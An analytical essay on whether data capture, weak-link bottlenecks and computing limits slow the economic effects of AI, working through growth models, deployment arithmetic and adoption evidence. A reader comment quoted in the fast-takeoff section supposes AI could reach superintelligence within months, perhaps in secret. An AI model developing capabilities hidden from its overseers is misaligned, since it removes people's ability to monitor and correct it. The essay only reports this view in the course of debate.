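Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over several decades. Jones and Tonetti's growth model suggests why slow progress in some tasks would hold back the whole economy. These works, together with what firms pay for data, support the following argument.

1. AI changes the economy when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it.
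2. To do a job at a particular firm, an AI system needs information about that firm, and nobody has written much of it down.
3. Each firm has to capture this information for itself.
4. Better AI does not make capture much faster.
5. Total output can't grow much faster than the essential tasks that AI still can't do.

If all of this is true, physical output will grow slowly even if AI capability improves very quickly.

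Kapoor and Narayanan illustrate the need for real-world experience by comparing self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. The cars also improved through a loop, in which better software could drive in more conditions and so collect better data. But this took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of testing. Kapoor and Narayanan expect similar loops in every industry and, for more complex tasks, in individual organisations. Privacy concerns and regulation would limit how much organisations could learn from each other.

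The newsletter AI as Normal Technology predicts that AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's confidence in that view.

Their historical example, electrification, is weaker evidence about data. Productivity showed little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until factory owners rearranged their buildings around production lines, which they would have had to do even with perfect records.

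The history of electricity is also not enough to show that better AI won't speed up capture. AI may be able to do some of the capture itself, by reading paper files or asking an operator why a sheet was bowed, which electric motors could not do.

### How much the remaining tasks hold back

Jones and Tonetti call an essential task that is hard to improve a "weak link". They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while output of the others stayed the same. If the automated tasks make up a share *s* of today's costs, output rises to

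$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

times its old level, where *σ* again measures how easily one task can replace another. The table applies this formula to different shares.

| Share of costs automated | Output if *σ* is 0.3 | If *σ* is 0.5 | If *σ* is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (all software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One-third (all cognitive work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
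| Two-thirds | 1.6 times | 3 times | 27 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 in most of their calculations. At that value, automating all cognitive work perfectly adds only about 19% to output (they report 18%). At 0.75, the same automation more than triples output. Much of the disagreement about takeoff therefore depends on a number that nobody can yet measure for an economy with advanced AI.

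The formula also assumes that displaced office workers don't add to output elsewhere. If they were as numerous as other workers and all learned to do the remaining human jobs equally well, output would rise by about 48% with *σ* at 0.3, even if existing machines did no more than before. The gain from moving workers is also limited. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, describes an economy where people only write articles and construct buildings, and both are needed. If AI makes writing 100 times faster, nearly all the writers can become builders, but the economy only doubles in size.

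To estimate growth over time, Jones and Tonetti let machines take over more tasks as they improve. They run the model at two speeds.

| If machines improve as fast as they did in | Growth rate | Income per person |
|---|---|---|
| US private business since 1950 | 2.5% a year by 2075 | 13% above the old trend in 2060 |
| The computer industry | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 | Infinite by about 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks |

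The faster simulation starts with 4.2% growth in 2020, about twice the economy's usual rate, so it already overstates recent growth. Its infinite income, like the data model's infinite output, is a sign that the model leaves out some physical limit.

Neither simulation includes capture costs, which would delay machines taking over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti's history suggests that such delays could slow growth considerably. They estimate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, US private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Improving existing machines would have made up little of that loss.

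That estimate relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks machines took over and when. In the main estimate, machines' productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If machines took over tasks half as fast as those answers indicate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points, so the 87% figure is much less certain than it looks.

### If capture takes 70% of the time

Suppose the bracket factory needs 20 months to deploy an AI system, and data capture takes 14 of them. If AI makes everything else ten times faster, the other six months shrink to 0.6. The project still takes 14.6 months, so deployment is only 1.37 times as fast. Even if everything else took no time, deployment would be only 1.43 times as fast.

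AI can speed up capture as well. If capture takes a share *q* of the original time, and AI makes it *c* times faster and the rest *r* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\frac{q}{c}+\frac{1-q}{r}}$$

The table keeps *q* at 0.7 and *r* at 10.

| How much faster capture becomes | Length of project | How much faster deployment becomes |
|---|---|---|
| No faster | 14.6 months | 1.37 times |
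| 2 times | 7.6 months | 2.6 times |
| 5 times | 3.4 months | 5.9 times |
| 10 times | 2 months | 10 times |

Capture probably won't speed up evenly. Suppose eight of the 14 months go on reading records, writing code and cleaning data, which AI has already made much cheaper, and six go on getting permission and fitting sensors. If AI makes only the computer work ten times faster, the project takes 6.8 months, and getting permission and fitting sensors account for 88% of that time.

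The 70% is only an illustration, and may well be too high. In the earlier example of a crack-detection system, data made up 16% of the cost under the harsher assumptions. If capture also took 16% of the deployment time, and AI made only the other work ten times faster, deployment would be 4.1 times as fast. Costs are a poor guide to time, though, because a two-month wait for permission may cost almost nothing. Much of the other work, such as agreeing on new jobs and training staff, is also unlikely to become ten times faster.

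As with ERP, when firms start may matter more than how long each project takes. Suppose firms start at a steady rate over ten years. If each project takes 20 months, the last firm finishes after 11 years and eight months. Cutting every project to 7.4 months brings the finish forward by only about a year. Capture costs would then slow the economy mainly by discouraging firms from starting.

### The case for a fast takeoff

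AI developers don't have to wait for factories to install sensors, because AI research takes place mostly on computers, which record the experiments automatically. A model can get better at writing and testing software without data from a factory floor.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model can't represent AI research that mainly speeds up more AI research, because it has a single stock of ideas that improves every kind of machine. Coey also suggests counting AI systems as digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population. Supporters of fast timelines might also argue, according to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, that a system that becomes superhuman at programming may develop general skills that help it learn other work with little feedback.

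Some readers raised similar objections to the former Palantir employee's account of data integration. One argued that AI capable of research would not need to work through existing companies, because it could learn from published papers and public datasets, control robots and run its own experiments. This reader thought AI might go from human-level ability to superintelligence within a few months, perhaps in secret. The former employee agreed that an AI system running its own experiments could do without companies' private data, but expected such systems to start with simple procedures, such as moving liquids between test tubes, and to take much longer to master everything a chemist does at a bench.

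Kapoor and Narayanan reply in AI as Normal Technology that an AI system can't remove limits outside itself by improving its own design. This is a good reply to anyone who expects factories to change suddenly, but it is less convincing about AI research, where the developer already controls the computers and the data. They also acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does become able to improve itself.

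**Cheaper capture.** Another reader, who worked in the software industry, expected AI to speed up data integration by orders of magnitude. The reader thought large companies already understood the value of their data and would have systems for sharing and analysing it within a few years at most. AI agents can now write much of the code that connects these systems, but companies still take 18 to 36 months to move to SAP's current software, so the agents have not yet made large projects quick.

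AI may also need less preparation than older software did. Second Thoughts raises the possibility that AI could adapt to a job, whereas earlier technologies required people to change the job. For instance, if a system can read paper work orders, the bracket factory can delay replacing them.

AI could raise the return on capturing data. A supermarket's first barcode scanners would have taken more than eight years to pay for themselves. If AI had made the same data five times as valuable, they would have done so in about 20 months. Weak links raise the return further, because the tasks that hold back output become more expensive. In the example where AI does all cognitive work and *σ* is 0.3, the economy spends about 79% more on each remaining task, so a sensor that saves a tenth of the cost of one of these tasks is worth about 79% more than before.

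Coey points out that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model can't target particular tasks, but that in practice firms would have strong reasons to direct research at the bottlenecks. For the same reasons, they would record flattening at the bracket factory before adding another sensor to a well-recorded press. But paying more for data on how a new press runs in its twentieth year can't make that data available any sooner.

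Many firms need their own data, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, but the firms can collect it at the same time. Suppose 100,000 factories each need 500 hours of on-site work. The total is 50 million hours, which 25,000 full-time technicians could complete in a year. A country that wanted to do this could probably train that many technicians within a few years, though getting the managers of all 100,000 factories to agree to the work could take longer.

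These arguments explain why Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) can accept much of Jones's reasoning and still expect growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It responds to a version of Jones's paper whose fastest scenario had growth reaching 13% by that year, and argues that automation will happen earlier than Jones assumes. Capture costs are one reason to doubt that automation could spread that quickly to physical work, though they matter less if new plants replace old ones.

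### Building new plants instead of converting old ones

A company building a new factory can choose presses that share a clock, mark every bracket and put cameras where nothing blocks the view. It doesn't have to reconcile twenty years of part numbers. A reader from a clinical research company said that drug trial records are similarly easy to combine if staff can enter only standard terms from the start. Otherwise, people may spend thousands of hours cleaning the records at the end.

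New firms could therefore grow faster than existing firms can change. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, argued in early 2026 that AI might improve itself rapidly but organisations would still adopt it slowly, as they did with earlier technologies. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) agrees, but asks why slow organisations would survive if new rivals became much more productive. If a few small firms took most of the sales, surveys could show that few workers relied on AI even if those workers produced much of the output.

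This has some support, since younger American manufacturers that used AI had no early productivity losses, but young firms differ from old ones in many ways besides their records.

New plants would also take time to replace old ones. If 4% of the remaining old manufacturing capacity closes each year and fully instrumented plants replace it, half of all capacity will be new after 17 years. If AI makes new plants so profitable that the rate rises to 15%, reaching half will take just over four years. At that pace, builders, machinery and power might be scarcer than data. The Gradient points out that regulation and complex physical processes also slow housing, energy, transport and healthcare, which together make up more than a third of US output.

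A new plant doesn't start with the tacit knowledge of experienced workers. Sensors would record every failure at a new bracket factory from the first day, but learning what an experienced operator already knows might still require spoiling a lot of steel.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Capability has advanced quickly where AI doesn't need new data from the physical world. In May 2026, Google reported that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for about $917 in usage fees. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues objected that the "single prompt" behind it was thousands of lines long, and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still counted it as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. Students often build simple operating systems, so the agents had plenty of public examples to learn from.

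Robots have improved too, but with more effort spent collecting data. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on simulated robot tasks after only a few demonstrations, which suggests that training robots could become cheaper. If such results carry over to real workplaces, progress made on a computer could reduce the data that physical work requires.

Use has grown much less evenly. In 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan reported in AI as Normal Technology that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose its "thinking" models on any given day, nearly a year after OpenAI released the first one. Using these models required no new sensors or data cleaning. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so the obstacle was probably a confusing menu or a lack of interest. Slow adoption is therefore poor evidence of high capture costs unless there is evidence against simpler explanations.

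In a survey by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors reported using AI, but this included having it transcribe their dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Transcription is a form of data capture, so AI may be spreading fastest where it saves people the work of keeping records.

Good figures for physical work are harder to find. The Census Bureau's survey of factories dates from 2021, so it can't show how fast they adopted AI in 2025 or 2026. Individual projects show that adoption is happening, but with a lot of human help. For example, OpenAI's engineers work with the machinery maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice about applying pesticides (Kapoor and Narayanan), but those engineers can't visit every farm.

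The most direct evidence that data problems slow AI adoption comes from business surveys collected by an analyst at AEI, an American think tank. Managers consistently blamed fragmented, low-quality data and disconnected computer systems. They also blamed organisational change and the difficulty of measuring results. Few of the firms using AI in the earlier Census survey had blamed data, but managers may have discovered more data problems as they tried more ambitious projects. The analyst warns against relying too much on these surveys, and bad data is a convenient explanation for a manager whose project has failed.

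Some well-understood physical work remains manual for reasons unrelated to data. The Gradient notes that London Underground still employs train drivers, although the technology to automate some or all of their work has existed for decades. Driving a train on a fixed track is much easier to record than doing a repair on a building site. The example suggests that complete data would do little to speed up some physical industries.

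### When computing is the limit

Physical work could also lag because it takes too much computing. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that seeing and moving, which people find easy, can take a computer far more effort than logic or mathematics. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds this idea to a growth model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which AI can do any work given enough computing. The amount of a task that gets done is

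$$X=L+\frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

where *L* is hours of human labour, *Q* is the computing used for the task, and *α* is the computing needed to replace one hour of human work. In Restrepo's model, AI eventually takes over all essential work, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Bara makes *α* much higher for physical tasks and infinite for some of them, so people keep those tasks and a share of income.

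Data do not appear in this equation. It assumes that machines already have the skill and asks how much computing they need to use it. If a robot flattens steel perfectly but needs a roomful of chips to do so, cheaper computing will help. If it has never encountered a bowed sheet, it needs to practise or watch someone else. (Simulation blurs the difference, because developers can use computing to generate some of the missing data.)

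In Bara's numerical example, AI can take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92 years. These dates depend on an apparent mistake in the units. Bara puts the world's AI computing capacity at 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second, but the example starts with 10<sup>22</sup> per year, about 30 million times less. Bara says the example adjusts the units to match each other, which would not affect the general argument but does affect the dates. The example also replaces only 500,000 full-time workers, which makes automation look easier. The table recalculates the wait for physical work.

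| Computing available at the start | Growth in computing | Workers to replace | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> operations per year | 22% a year | 500,000 | 92 years |
| 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second | 22% a year | 500,000 | 6 years |
| 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second | 22% a year | 500 million | 40 years |
| 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second | Doubles every year | 500 million | 12 years |

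These numbers show that the 92-year wait is not evidence of a slow takeoff. They are not forecasts, because the amount of computing needed for an hour of physical work is a rough guess.

Bara's model also allows fast growth even if people always do some physical work. It sets *σ* to 1, which means cognitive and physical work can replace each other more easily than tasks can in Jones and Tonetti's model. Output grows by about 10% a year if each kind of work accounts for half of income, computing grows by about 20% a year, and human work doesn't improve. With *σ* at 0.3, the same physical work would eventually stop growth. That result depends less on whether data or computing keeps people in these jobs than on how much the economy needs the jobs.

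### Which claims about takeoff survive

For software, mathematics and most AI research, the evidence does not support the claim that AI capability can't take off until the physical economy has better records. The claim is more plausible for robotics, where a system may need demonstrations and has to make some of its mistakes on real objects. Even in robotics, general-purpose models are reducing the amount of data a new task requires.

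Physical output is unlikely to jump as soon as AI matches human ability. A highly capable AI system could plan thousands of factories at once, but people or robots would still have to install equipment, connect power and test the results at each site. New firms could avoid converting old plants, but they would have to build new ones.

High capture costs today are not enough to keep economic growth slow for decades. Capture would also have to remain slow as AI improved, poorly recorded tasks would have to be hard to do without, and new plants would have to be unable to replace old ones quickly. Each of these is possible, but the fact that existing firms have captured data slowly doesn't show that they will hold once AI can do much of the capture work and the data are worth far more.

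The best-supported claim is that software and research will speed up well before most physical work does, though the gap could be short or long. Cheaper sensors, robots that can install them, and pooled data would shorten it. Tasks that require waiting for rare failures, a growing season, or a regulator's decision would lengthen it.

A long gap would not necessarily make AI safer. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay the large economic gains, because growth accelerates only after AI takes over the vast majority of tasks. But weak links may bring some dangers forward, since damaging a single essential link can harm everything that depends on it. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. For example, someone could use AI to break into a power company's computers even if factories still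 lacked accurate records.
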